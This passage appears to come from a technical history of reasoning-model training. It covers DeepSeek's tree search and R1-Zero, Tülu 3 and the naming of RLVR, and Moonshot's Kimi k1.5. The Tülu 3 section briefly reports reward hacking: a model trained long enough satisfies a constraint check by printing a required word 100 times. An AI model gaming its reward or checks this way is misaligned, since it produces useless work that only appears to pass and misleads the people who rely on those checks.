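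DeepSeek ran into two problems as it scaled up tree search. First, the search has far more options than in chess, where a position usually allows a few dozen moves, because a language model can choose among more than 100,000 tokens for each next token. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but the model could then get stuck on solutions that were better only than similar ones. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, so its mistakes directly make the solutions worse. DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model precise enough to keep the policy steadily improving, which AlphaGo had depended on.

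As with process reward models, DeepSeek gives no scores, model sizes or amounts of computation. It concludes that tree search can improve answers when a good value model is already available, but that getting a model to improve itself repeatedly through search remains an unsolved problem. This conclusion is narrower than people sometimes make it.

rStar-Math does not really contradict this. Requiring code that runs removed many bad steps, and small models made it cheap to complete many solutions per problem. But those advantages apply to math problems with a definite answer, and DeepSeek wanted a method for general reasoning. The gains also slowed down. With search, accuracy on MATH went from 75.2% after the first round to 86.6%, 87.0% and 89.4%. Four rounds say little about whether the improvement would have continued for as long as R1-Zero's training did.

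Guan and colleagues agreed with DeepSeek that precise step values are hard to obtain, so they trained their judge on pairs. Yet with a judge trained directly on the imprecise values, their system still scored 46.7% on the AIME, solving only one problem fewer out of 30 than with the pair-trained judge. Imprecise values were evidently good enough for a few rounds of school and competition mathematics, but they may not be for a policy that trains against them for thousands of training steps.

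Formal proofs suit search better, because Lean rejects invalid steps immediately. *DeepSeek-R1* lists DeepSeek's own prover among earlier examples of guided search, so the company knew that search could work when a checker pruned the tree.

### Search compared with R1's long reasoning

Both approaches gave good results on the AIME, so the comparison depends on the computing resources a developer has. A 7B model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1 scored 55.5% with a single answer. rStar-Math's 7B model scored 26.7% with a single answer and needed a search over 64 solutions to reach 53.3%. With a majority vote over 64 answers, DeepSeek's model reached 83.3%. At 1.5 billion parameters the gap was smaller, with 52.7% for the vote and 46.7% for the search. However, R1-style answers are much longer, so generating 64 of them can take far more computation, and the training data came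 from R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters.

Search does better in a comparison without such a teacher. Starting from Qwen2-Math-7B, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on checked answers scored 22.3% on the AIME with one answer per problem. With the same base model, rStar-Math reached 43.3% by searching over 16 solutions. rStar-Math had the advantage of extra attempts and of training data produced by a stronger 7B model, so its higher score does not prove that search is the better training method. But a team with only small models had good reason to choose search in early 2025.

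R1's advantage was simplicity at scale. Its reasoning doesn't have to be divided into steps, and it needs no judge or program to manage a tree. R1 also adjusts how long it reasons to the difficulty of the problem, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems from 2024 competitions and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Snell and colleagues had needed 2,048 sample answers per question to estimate difficulty before choosing a method, and they left that computation out of their comparisons. Moonshot also decided against tree search for Kimi k1.5.

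DeepSeek still thought search could be useful on top of long reasoning. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems when it gave one answer. When it gave 64, at least one was right for 90.0% of the problems, so a method that chose well among them could raise the score. Majority voting already raised it to 86.7%.

### Tree search in 2025 and 2026

Researchers kept working on search after R1, but it was no longer the leading explanation of how reasoning models work. The machine learning conference ICML selected rStar-Math for an oral presentation in 2025. In February of that year, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a 7B model with well-chosen extra computation at answer time could beat both o1 and R1 on MATH and AIME problems. It also found that the best method depended heavily on the model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the question. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty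 (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and similarly reported in December, in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, that no single method was best in every case.

Some researchers have added tree search to R1-style training. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find solutions during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on problems with known answers. It has to limit how far each point in the tree extends, as DeepSeek did. It builds solutions from 256-token pieces, with at most about 64 pieces per solution. Longer pieces made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find.

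*MARVEL* (2026), a research assistant, uses tree search outside mathematics, to decide which follow-up questions to pursue when it looks for documents. Each branch is a whole question, so the tree is far smaller than the space of possible text, which was too large for DeepSeek's attempt at tree search.

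## Tülu 3 and the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In November 2024, while other groups were trying to rebuild o1, the Allen Institute for AI published a recipe for training a general chat assistant. The institute, a Seattle nonprofit, built its Tülu 3 models from the base models of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the institute's tests, they did better than Meta's own instruction-tuned versions and the commercial models GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The last step of the recipe was reinforcement learning on checked answers. The Tülu 3 team called the method novel and named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name people now also use for R1's training.

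### The last of three stages

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on examples of many skills. The second was preference tuning with Direct Preference Optimization, the method V-STaR had used to train its verifier. For this stage, models wrote several responses to the same prompt, and a language model judged which were better.

Nathan Lambert, one of the project's leaders, discussed the work around the time of its release in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*. He guessed that the judging had cost more than $50,000 and that human judges would have cost millions. The team also tried PPO with a reward model for preference tuning, but couldn't get it to beat the simpler method.

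RLVR was the third training stage and needed no judge. It began as a side question for about two of the project's 10 to 15 active contributors. Lambert thought that data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. In the previous generation, moving from Direct Preference Optimization to PPO had gained about 1%, while moving from Tülu 2 to Tülu 3 gained about 14%, which he attributed to data and process.

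### The objective and what it aims for

A response y to a prompt x gets the reward

v(x, y) = 10 if it passes the check, and 0 otherwise

The rest of the objective is the same as in reinforcement learning from human feedback: the average reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. The reference model, π_ref, is the model after preference tuning. The choice of 10 as the reward is arbitrary, because dividing the whole objective by 10 gives an equivalent one with a reward of 1 and a penalty weight of β/10.

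Because the reward has only two values, it is easy to work out the ideal policy for this objective:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(v(x, y) / β)

If β is 0.05, for example, the probability of every correct response is multiplied by e²⁰⁰, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Wrong responses practically disappear, and the correct ones keep their relative probabilities. The ideal result is therefore the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out, which is also roughly the goal of a STaR-style filter.

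This ideal policy stays close to the starting model. In the earlier example, the model answers the primes question correctly a quarter of the time. Removing the wrong answers gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.25), or 1.39, so the penalty is 0.05 × 1.39 = 0.07, while the average reward rises from 2.5 to 10. Real training doesn't reach this policy exactly, and it also changes behavior that the reward doesn't depend on. The KL penalty is meant to limit those side effects.

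The team optimized the objective with PPO and initialized the value network from a trained reward model. Lambert explained in the interview that without this initialization, the network needs many updates before its predictions for the early tokens are useful.

### Thirty thousand prompts with three kinds of check

The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, none of them programming problems. About a quarter came from GSM8K and another quarter from MATH. For both, a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as including a certain word or writing at least 100 words.

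Tülu 3 limited responses to 2,048 tokens. This was twice the limit in ReFT and DeepSeekMath and the same as for DeepSeek's prover, but far too short for the kind of reasoning o1 produced on hard problems.

The gains over the preceding stage were modest. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions with checkable constraints, much like those in the training set.

| Tülu 3 8B | After preference tuning | After RLVR |
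|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 |

On GSM8K, the model made about a fifth fewer mistakes. The average covers about a dozen scores, so the three gains in the table are enough to explain its whole rise, and the other abilities stayed about the same. For the 70B model, the average rose from 75.9 to 76.0, too small a difference to mean much.

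The GSM8K gain was probably small in part because the earlier stages had already brought the score close to its ceiling. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning on the 8B Llama model always leveled off at 87 or 88 on this test, whatever fine-tuning came before it, and the first two stages could reliably reach about 85. On one of the institute's own OLMo models, the same kind of training raised the score from 60 to 75. Lambert attributed the ceiling to the base model but said the team didn't know what determined it. Like DeepSeek's failed trials on its smaller models, this suggests that the starting model mattered at least as much as the training method.

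### What happened when the team pushed harder

The Tülu 3 team found that adding a reward model's score to the result of the check introduced noise. Havrilla and colleagues had similarly seen little benefit from a reward model when they could check answers directly. Opinion was still divided, since the Qwen team had combined the two signals two months before Tülu 3. But the Tülu result supports DeepSeek's choice to train R1-Zero without a reward model, and it is useful evidence because it comes from a separate group that used different models and a different algorithm.

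The team also found that models that drifted too far from their starting point scored lower on other benchmarks. Lambert told Cognitive Revolution how training on checkable instructions can go wrong. If a prompt asks for a certain word and a response of at least 100 words, a model trained for long enough prints that word 100 times and stops. This passes the check, much as a solution to the primes question can reach 77 by counting 9 as a prime. The weak check does much more damage here because a useless response satisfies it completely.

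In one of the excessive runs, the team trained a model on a single area of mathematics for much longer than was practical. Two members reading its output noticed it writing phrases like "wait, let me check that", which had drawn attention in o1's published reasoning and would later appear in R1's. Nobody had trained the model on o1's chains of thought or edited its reasoning to include such phrases. The model still did well on the one test it was training for, but its scores on normal evaluations had collapsed.

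Lambert treated this mostly as a curiosity. He said it was a single example, and that people he trusted had seen Llama models do the same thing without such training when sampled at a very high temperature. That makes it weak evidence that reinforcement learning had created the behavior. But he thought OpenAI had probably used the same type of training for o1, with much more reinforcement learning, many more subjects, and a mix of fixed and learned checks. He expected Anthropic and Google to have equivalents within about five months. DeepSeek, which he didn't name in that forecast, released R1 two months later.

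The Tülu team had little reason to pursue the strange run, since they wanted a good general assistant and this model was no longer one. DeepSeek accepted a similar drawback with R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's output was hard to read and mixed languages, and the company added further training stages to turn the approach into a usable product. The order of the stages may therefore have mattered as much as the reward. In Tülu 3, reinforcement learning came last and had to preserve what the earlier stages had achieved, while for R1 it came early enough that later stages could fix the problems it caused.

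### How novel was the novel method?

The Tülu 3 paper calls RLVR "novel" but also describes it as a simpler form of methods such as STaR and TRICE, and of reinforcement learning from execution feedback, which RLEF uses. It says VinePPO had already used verifiable rewards for mathematics.

Tülu 3's method was less new than the paper suggests. ReFT, which appeared ten months earlier, also combined PPO, a KL penalty and a plain answer check, so for math problems the two methods are nearly the same. Starting from a finished assistant was not entirely new either, as RLEF had applied test-based rewards to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 a month before Tülu 3, though only for programming.

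In the textbook chapter on reasoning models, Lambert locates the innovation in applying rewards for checked answers to language models without losing their general abilities, which he considers the hard part. In his view, Tülu 3 mattered most because it held up across a broad set of evaluations. The benchmark averages support this, but they show mainly that a small amount of this training does no harm. They don't show that a long run would be equally safe, and the run that produced "wait, let me check that" suggests it would not be.

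Tülu 3 coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It trained a general assistant with supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, then added a single reinforcement learning stage that rewarded both correct math answers and responses that met the constraints in an instruction. The instruction constraints are probably the most original part, because they extended checked rewards beyond mathematics, code and proofs to ordinary requests.

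The open release may have been the larger contribution in practice. The institute published the models, training data, code and recipe, so other groups could rerun the whole process and change one part at a time. DeepSeek did not release R1's training data. Lambert said in a 2026 lecture, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, that Open-Reasoner-Zero, released in February 2025, provided the first public dataset and code for R1-style training from a base model.

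### From "ground truth" to "verifiable"

Lambert recounts that the team first planned to call the method RL with Ground Truth rewards, or RLGT. "Ground truth" suits a math problem with one known answer, but "verifiable" also covers programs and instructions that have many acceptable responses and only a way of checking them. Around the release, Lambert was still unsure that the new name would last and told Cognitive Revolution that it "might get changed in the paper".

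The name RLVR also had competitors. Gehring and colleagues used "reinforcement learning from execution feedback", and some work on theorem proving used "reinforcement learning from verifier feedback" (RLVF). Each of these names referred to one kind of task or checker, whereas RLVR described the reward itself.

DeepSeek used none of them for R1. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described R1-Zero's reward as a "rule-based reward system" with accuracy rewards and format rewards. The list of contributions in the revised version credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing what "outcome-based RL" could do, and the conclusion refers to "pure RL" and to tasks that a verifier can evaluate. DeepSeek also doesn't cite Tülu 3, so other people evidently applied the label to R1.

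By July 2025 the name RLVR was common enough to appear in the title of a podcast episode. Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution*, an interview with Lambert, credits the Tülu 3 paper with first proposing the method. In January 2026, another podcast's host introduced RLVR as something "popularized by DeepSeek R1" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*). Lambert replied that his team had come up with the term before R1 but didn't take much credit for popularizing reinforcement learning at scale. In his view, DeepSeek made the training breakthrough by scaling it up.

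Lambert also suggested that a small academic training stage could give the whole field its name because closed companies can say only so much about their methods. This lets academics coin widely used terms even when they lack the computing power to train the largest models. By 2025 the field also needed a good name, because the choice between checking answers with a fixed rule and scoring them with a learned model had turned out to affect how far training could go. Lambert noted that nobody had found anything like o1's training plot for training on human preferences, where the best-known scaling study is about over-optimizing the reward model.

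Tülu 3 and R1 are best seen as parallel projects in their use of checked rewards, though using one name for both makes R1 look like a descendant of Tülu 3. DeepSeek's prover had used checked rewards three months before Tülu 3 came out, and R1 used DeepSeek's own GRPO instead of the PPO setup in the Tülu recipe.

Lambert later separated them in much the same way. The September 2026 edition of his textbook has one heading for Tülu 3, "Introducing RLVR to Instruct Models", and another for R1, "Scaling RLVR for Reasoning" (Lambert). In the chapter on reasoning, he names the earlier model o1 as one of the first two to use this type of training successfully, though o1's use of it remains an inference.

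The name is now used more loosely. Developers also train models on open-ended tasks, where a second language model writes a list of criteria and scores each response against it. Lambert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this is not necessarily verifiable in the way mathematics and code are. In the 2026 lecture, Lambert still teaches human feedback and verifiable rewards as separate, but adds that the division is rarely clean in practice because developers mix several kinds of reward in the same training run.

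## Kimi k1.5 and the other reasoning models released alongside R1

While the Tülu 3 team was adding a short stage of checked rewards to a general assistant, Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were preparing direct rivals to o1, all released between November 2024 and January 2025. Only DeepSeek and Moonshot explained their training in any detail, and they did so in the same week. Comparing R1 with Moonshot's model, Kimi k1.5, is therefore the best available way to tell how much of R1's training method was particular to DeepSeek.

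### The order of releases

DeepSeek released the first of these models, R1-Lite-Preview, on its website on November 20, 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model performed at the level of o1-preview on AIME and MATH, and reported that its AIME scores rose steadily as it reasoned for longer. Users could read the reasoning as the model wrote it. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each user got 50 free messages a day.

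In the announcement, DeepSeek promised open models but did not mention a training method. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1-Lite-Preview had fewer parameters than R1, and DeepSeek did not release V3, R1's base model, until December. DeepSeek could evidently train a long-reasoning model by November, but it may not yet have settled on R1's training method.

Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview a week later, with weights anyone could download. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described it as clearly inspired by o1. The model card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview*, lists the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting point but describes the training stages only as "Pretraining & Post-training". The card also warns that the model can mix languages, as R1-Zero did, or reason in circles without reaching an answer. Alibaba published no research paper with the model, according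 to ETCentric's *Qwen with Questions* (2024).

More is known about the successor, QwQ-32B. *Compact Reasoning* describes two stages of reinforcement learning, the first for correct responses and the second for readability, with no fine-tuning beforehand. But QwQ-32B appeared in March 2025, when R1's training method was already public, so we can infer little from it about how Qwen trained the preview.

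Google dates the first release of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to December 19, 2024. *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"* (Willison, 2024) quotes Google's documentation, which says only that the model was trained to generate a "thinking process" as part of its response. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that more computation at answer time gave promising results. Neither statement reveals what Google rewarded.

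Google released an updated version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on January 21, 2025, the day after R1, so it can't have trained the model in response to R1. According to 9to5Google (2025), the model scored 73.3% on the 2024 AIME and 74.2% on GPQA Diamond. These scores are close to o1's 74.4% and 77.3%. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, linked the model to planning systems such as AlphaGo, but his comment is too vague to show whether the training used tree search.

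DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on January 20 with a technical report and a license that lets anyone use the weights commercially or train other models on the output. Moonshot, a Chinese company founded in 2023, presented Kimi k1.5 the same day. The Decoder's *Chinese OpenAI o1 challenger Kimi k1.5 now available as free web version* (2025), first published on January 21, describes Kimi k1.5 as following R1.

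### A warm-up on long reasoning

In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a model that had already gone through pretraining on text and images, followed by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it again on a small set of long reasoning examples. They generated these examples by prompting a model to plan, evaluate its own steps, reflect and explore alternatives, and kept only solutions they had verified.

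The k1.5 warm-up uses STaR's filter, but its prompts aim for a particular style of reasoning as well as a correct answer. The warm-up also limits what we can learn about R1-Zero from k1.5. Because k1.5 saw examples of reflection before reinforcement learning began, its later reflection can't show that the reward alone was enough to produce it.

Moonshot was stricter than DeepSeek about which questions to use. Du and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions, true-or-false questions and proofs, because a model could get credit for these without sound reasoning. They also had a model guess answers without reasoning, and removed any question it got right within eight tries. DeepSeek kept multiple-choice questions for R1.

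### A judge that reasons about math answers

A program that compares text will reject (a + 2)(a − 2) when the recorded answer is a² − 4, though the two are equal. Moonshot handled this with a trained judge that saw the question, the known answer and the model's response. Du and colleagues built two versions, each from about 800,000 examples:

- The classic version, modeled on the reward model in InstructGPT, outputs a single score.
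- The other writes out its reasoning first and then gives a verdict.

In manual spot checks, the classic judge was right about 84.4% of the time and the reasoning judge about 98.5%. Moonshot used the reasoning judge for training but doesn't report a comparison of training runs with the two judges, so it's unclear how much the greater accuracy improved k1.5.

A learned model computes this reward, so it is not strictly a verifiable one. But the model only checks whether two answers match, like the language models that DeepSeek used to compare some answers with known ones.

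For programming, Moonshot needed tests that many problems on the web lack. It had k1.5 write test generators, using a library made for this purpose, and then filtered the results against submissions known to be correct:

1. Generate 50 tests for each problem.
2. Run ten correct submissions on each test, and keep the test if at least seven of them give matching results.
3. Keep the problem if at least nine of the ten submissions pass all the remaining tests.

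Of 1,000 sampled contest problems, about 614 had outputs that a simple comparison could check. Moonshot obtained at least 40 valid tests for 463 of these, and 323 problems entered the training set. Filtering tests against correct submissions is a good way to remove faulty tests, but it can't establish whether the remaining tests catch bugs. DeepSeek checked this directly by selecting tests that known wrong submissions failed.

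### The objective and the missing value network

In each iteration, the current policy π_i serves as the reference model, and training seeks a high average reward minus a KL penalty with weight τ. As with Tülu 3, this objective has an exact ideal policy:

π*(y | x) = π_i(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z

Here r is the reward, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

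r(x, y) − τ · log Z = τ · log [π*(y | x) / π_i(y | x)]

This equation holds for every response, no matter which model wrote it. Du and colleagues therefore put the policy being trained, π, in place of π* and minimize the squared difference between the two sides. For k responses to one question, the resulting update follows

(1/k) Σ_j [ (r_j − r̄) · ∇log π(y_j | x) − (τ/2) · ∇(log [π(y_j | x) / π_i(y_j | x)])² ]

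The average reward r̄ replaces τ · log Z, which is hard to calculate. As τ grows, τ · log Z approaches the average reward. In the earlier group of four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. Estimating τ · log Z from the same four rewards gives 0.36 if τ is 1 and 0.26 if τ is 10.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient with the group's average reward as its baseline, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The second term starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from π_i in either direction, so it discourages large changes, much as GRPO's clipping and KL penalty do. After each iteration, the new policy becomes the reference.

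Moonshot used no value network either. Besides efficiency, Du and colleagues cite how a value network would treat mistakes in long reasoning. Suppose a model takes a wrong step halfway through a problem. An accurate value network would predict a lower chance of success, and training would penalize the step. If the model later notices the mistake and reaches the right answer, a reward for the whole response instead reinforces both the mistake and the recovery, so the model learns to work by trial and error.

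The argument is weaker than it looks, because a wrong step also appears in many responses that fail, and those failures count against the step. In standard policy-gradient theory, a perfect value network and a single reward for the whole response give the same update on average, although the single reward makes it noisier. A better reason to drop the value network is that real value networks are inaccurate, as Kazemnejad and colleagues had found with VinePPO. Du and colleagues present their argument as a hypothesis and don't test k1.5 against a version with a value network.

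### Controlling length and choosing problems

As reinforcement learning went on, k1.5's responses became much longer. Moonshot treated this partly as overthinking and added a length reward, which compares each response with the others to the same question:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Moonshot gave each response a length score, multiplied it by a weight and added it to the main reward. If the shortest response in a group has 1,000 tokens and the longest 5,000, a correct response scores +0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0 at 3,000 and −0.5 at 5,000. A wrong response gets the same penalty for being long but no bonus for being short. Because the penalty could slow down early training, the team left it out at first and introduced it later.

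Moonshot also controlled which problems the model practiced. Curriculum sampling starts training on easier problems and moves on to harder ones. Prioritized sampling chooses problems in proportion to 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts the model gets right, so a problem solved 20% of the time comes up eight times as often as one solved 90% of the time. This focuses training on weak areas, but it gives the highest priority to problems the model never solves, from which it learns nothing about how to answer.

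One very long response can also hold up a whole batch. Moonshot's solution, partial rollouts, limits how many tokens the model generates for a response in one iteration. The system saves an unfinished response and continues it in the next iteration. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, for example, a 40,000-token response would take three iterations, and only its last part would come from the newest policy. The training objective suits this because the equation behind it also holds for responses written by earlier policies. The system also detects when a response repeats itself and stops it early.

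### Turning long reasoning into short answers

Long reasoning is expensive to run, so Moonshot tried four ways to pass its benefits on to a model that answers briefly:

- Model merging averages the weights of the long-reasoning model and a shorter-answering one, with no further training.
- Shortest rejection sampling generates eight responses to a question and fine-tunes on the shortest correct one.
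- Direct Preference Optimization prefers the shortest correct response to longer ones, including correct responses that are at least 1.5 times as long.
- A second phase of reinforcement learning applies the length penalty and sharply lowers the maximum response length.

The last method used tokens most efficiently, and the resulting model scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens per response. The abstract reports gains of up to 550% over existing models with short reasoning, which matches the gap between this score and GPT-4o's 9.3%. The comparison somewhat favors k1.5, since GPT-4o had no comparable training in long reasoning. But the result shows that a model can keep much of what it gained from long reasoning when it has to answer more briefly. DeepSeek instead used distillation to pass R1's long reasoning on to smaller models.

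### Scores and ablations

Moonshot compared the long-reasoning version of k1.5 with o1. R1's scores come from DeepSeek's own tests.

| Test | Kimi k1.5 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.5% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 96.2% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (percentile among human competitors) | 94th | 94th | 96th |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 74.9% | 71.0% | – |
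| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 70.0% | 77.3% | – |

k1.5 and R1 were about equally good at competition mathematics, since their AIME scores differed by less than one problem out of 30. k1.5 clearly trailed o1 on MMMU and on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, where it scored 62.5% to o1's 67.2%.

Du and colleagues also ran smaller experiments to see which parts of the method mattered. They report these mostly as training curves.

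**Context length.** As a mid-sized model trained, its responses grew longer and its accuracy rose. Length grew fastest on the harder benchmarks. The final k1.5 run allowed a context of 128,000 tokens, and scores on hard problems were still improving. This doesn't prove that length caused the gains, because the model was learning other things at the same time. In a separate comparison of two model sizes trained on the same data, the smaller model could reach similar accuracy by reasoning for longer, but the larger one generally needed fewer tokens.

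**Learning from wrong answers.** The Moonshot team tried replacing its training objective with that of ReST, a forerunner of the ReST-EM method described earlier. ReST repeatedly imitates the best responses but never penalizes the wrong ones. Moonshot's own method, which does penalize them, needed considerably fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. About a year earlier, it had been unclear whether such negative gradients helped, and Havrilla and colleagues had even found that expert iteration beat PPO. Du and colleagues note that the gap is less pronounced in other domains. It may be larger for long reasoning because a long response can go wrong in many more ways.

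A model trained first on a uniform mixture of problems and then only on hard ones did significantly better than a model trained on the uniform mixture throughout. This supports using a curriculum, though the comparison doesn't test prioritized sampling separately.

The Kimi k1.5 paper reports no experiment that leaves out the warm-up, and none that adds tree search or a process reward model. On these choices, its results show only that a model can do well with a warm-up and without tree search or a process reward model.

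### k1.5 and R1 side by side

| | Kimi k1.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Instruction-tuned model with a warm-up on long reasoning | V3 base model with thousands of long reasoning examples (none for R1-Zero) |
| Reward for reasoning | Reasoning judge with the known answer for math, tests for code | Mainly fixed rules for math and logic, tests for code |
| Algorithm | Squared-error objective with the group's average reward as baseline | GRPO |
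| Value network | None | None |
| Tree search | None | Tried and dropped |
| Process rewards | None | Tried and dropped |
| Length control | Penalty for long responses, added after an initial phase | Maximum length only |
| Images | Yes | No |
| Released weights | No | Yes |

Both k1.5 and R1 were trained with rewards that check the final outcome, and neither learned from a value network's estimates. The Decoder nevertheless judged the two approaches significantly different, contrasting k1.5's focus on the final outcome with R1's rule-based feedback. The larger differences are in the warm-up, the length penalty and what the companies released. Moonshot did not publish k1.5's weights, so outsiders could read about the method but couldn't examine the model. Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, dates Moonshot's later open-weight Kimi K2 to July 2025 and a version with reasoning to that November.

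### What the agreement implies about novelty

Neither company could have taken its method from the other's report, because a training run of this size takes far longer than a day. Moonshot revised its report several times, most recently in June 2025, but The Decoder's article from January 21 already mentions the outcome reward, the length penalty and the lack of value functions and tree search. Moonshot therefore didn't add these points after studying R1.

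"Parallel" is the right label for the ideas that Kimi k1.5 and R1 share. Two companies using different base models and different training objectives reached almost the same AIME score, which also suggests that GRPO's exact formula was not essential. This fits DeepSeek's finding that a well-tuned PPO nearly matched GRPO.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both left out tree search and models that judge each reasoning step. This agreement is more informative than their agreement about rewarding correct answers, an idea that had been public for a year. In late 2024, many groups trying to rebuild o1 relied on search or step judges, and Du and colleagues write that earlier published work on reinforcement learning had not given competitive results. Because both teams still chose the simpler method, DeepSeek's thinly documented failures with search and process rewards are somewhat more credible. The support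 is modest because Moonshot published no failed trials of its own.

The two teams' results weren't fully independent, because both teams had seen o1's scores and published reasoning and could read the same papers, including DeepSeek's description of GRPO from February 2024. Moonshot's researchers could also have studied R1-Lite-Preview's visible reasoning for two months before k1.5 came out, though there is no evidence that they used it in training. Without o1, either company might have taken much longer or chosen a different method. Groups that tried the same method and failed had little reason to announce it, so we can't infer from two successes how likely the method was to work.

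Kimi k1.5 also has no counterpart to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with a short template. Moonshot showed its model how to reflect and explore before rewarding it for correct answers. The closest public precedent for R1-Zero remains the PPO run that Havrilla and colleagues did without fine-tuning the model first.

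## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, part by part

DeepSeek trained two models from the same base. R1-Zero went straight from learning to predict text to reinforcement learning, while R1 went through four stages, the first of which used some of R1-Zero's answers. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes both recipes but gives few settings. Most of the numbers below come from the revised version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), and its supplement.

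### R1-Zero's starting point and reward

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek put each question into a short template describing an assistant that first reasons and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. DeepSeek left out instructions telling the model to reflect, check its work or use any particular strategy, to see what the model would develop without them.

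At the start of training, the model solved 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME. That rate matters because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers, and DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If the model has a 15.6% chance of solving a question, all 16 answers will be wrong about 7% of the time (0.844¹⁶), so most groups contain a correct answer to learn from. At a 1% success rate, about 85% of groups would contain no correct answer.

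The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The format reward checked only that the model put its reasoning inside the right tags. The four earlier answers to the primes question ended in 77, 78, 75 and 58, and only 77 is correct. If each part of the reward is worth 1 and the last answer also breaks the format, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Once the model always follows the format, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The format point shared by all four answers then cancels out, and the advantages are +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as without a format reward. The format reward can therefore explain the tidy layout but not much of the later improvement in reasoning.

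### The training loop and its data

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. For speed, DeepSeek generated answers for 16 steps at once:

1. The current model writes 8,192 answers.
2. Fixed rules score them.
3. The system splits the answers at random into 16 batches of 512 and updates the model once on each batch.
4. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

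By the sixteenth update, the model has changed 15 times since it wrote the answers, so GRPO's clipping matters here, though it had no effect in DeepSeekMath's setup. For R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10, far above the common value of 0.2, so a token in a good answer could become up to 11 times as probable before the limit applied. DeepSeek found that a lower value cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while too high a value could make training unstable.

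R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 tokens after that, and their accuracy and length both jumped when the limit rose. The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or roughly 18 minutes per cycle.

| Domain | Questions | Type | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 26,000 | Problems with a number, expression or equation as the answer | Comparison with the known answer |
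| Code | 17,000 | Algorithm problems and bug fixing | Tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple choice | Comparison with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles, some of them computer-generated | Comparison with the known answer |

The 80,000 questions in the table don't match the paper's figure of 1.6 passes through the training data. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, which is more than four passes through 80,000. For that to be 1.6 passes, the training data would need to contain about 208,000 questions. Either the table leaves out some of the training data or DeepSeek counted passes in some other way.

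To keep test problems out of training, DeepSeek took its math questions only from competitions held before 2023. It also removed about six million math-related texts from the potential pretraining data because they shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test problem. It acknowledges that this filter can't catch paraphrases.

### What R1-Zero gained and lost

By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the 2024 AIME problems with one answer each, and 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 answers. The January version gives 71.0% for a single answer but the same 86.7% for the vote. The press release for the Nature paper (Nature Asia, 2025) uses 77.9%. A later checkpoint could explain the change, since accuracy jumped at step 8,200. But most of R1-Zero's other scores are identical in the two versions, so DeepSeek evidently didn't replace all the results.

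The improvement was largest on hard problems. On the three easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

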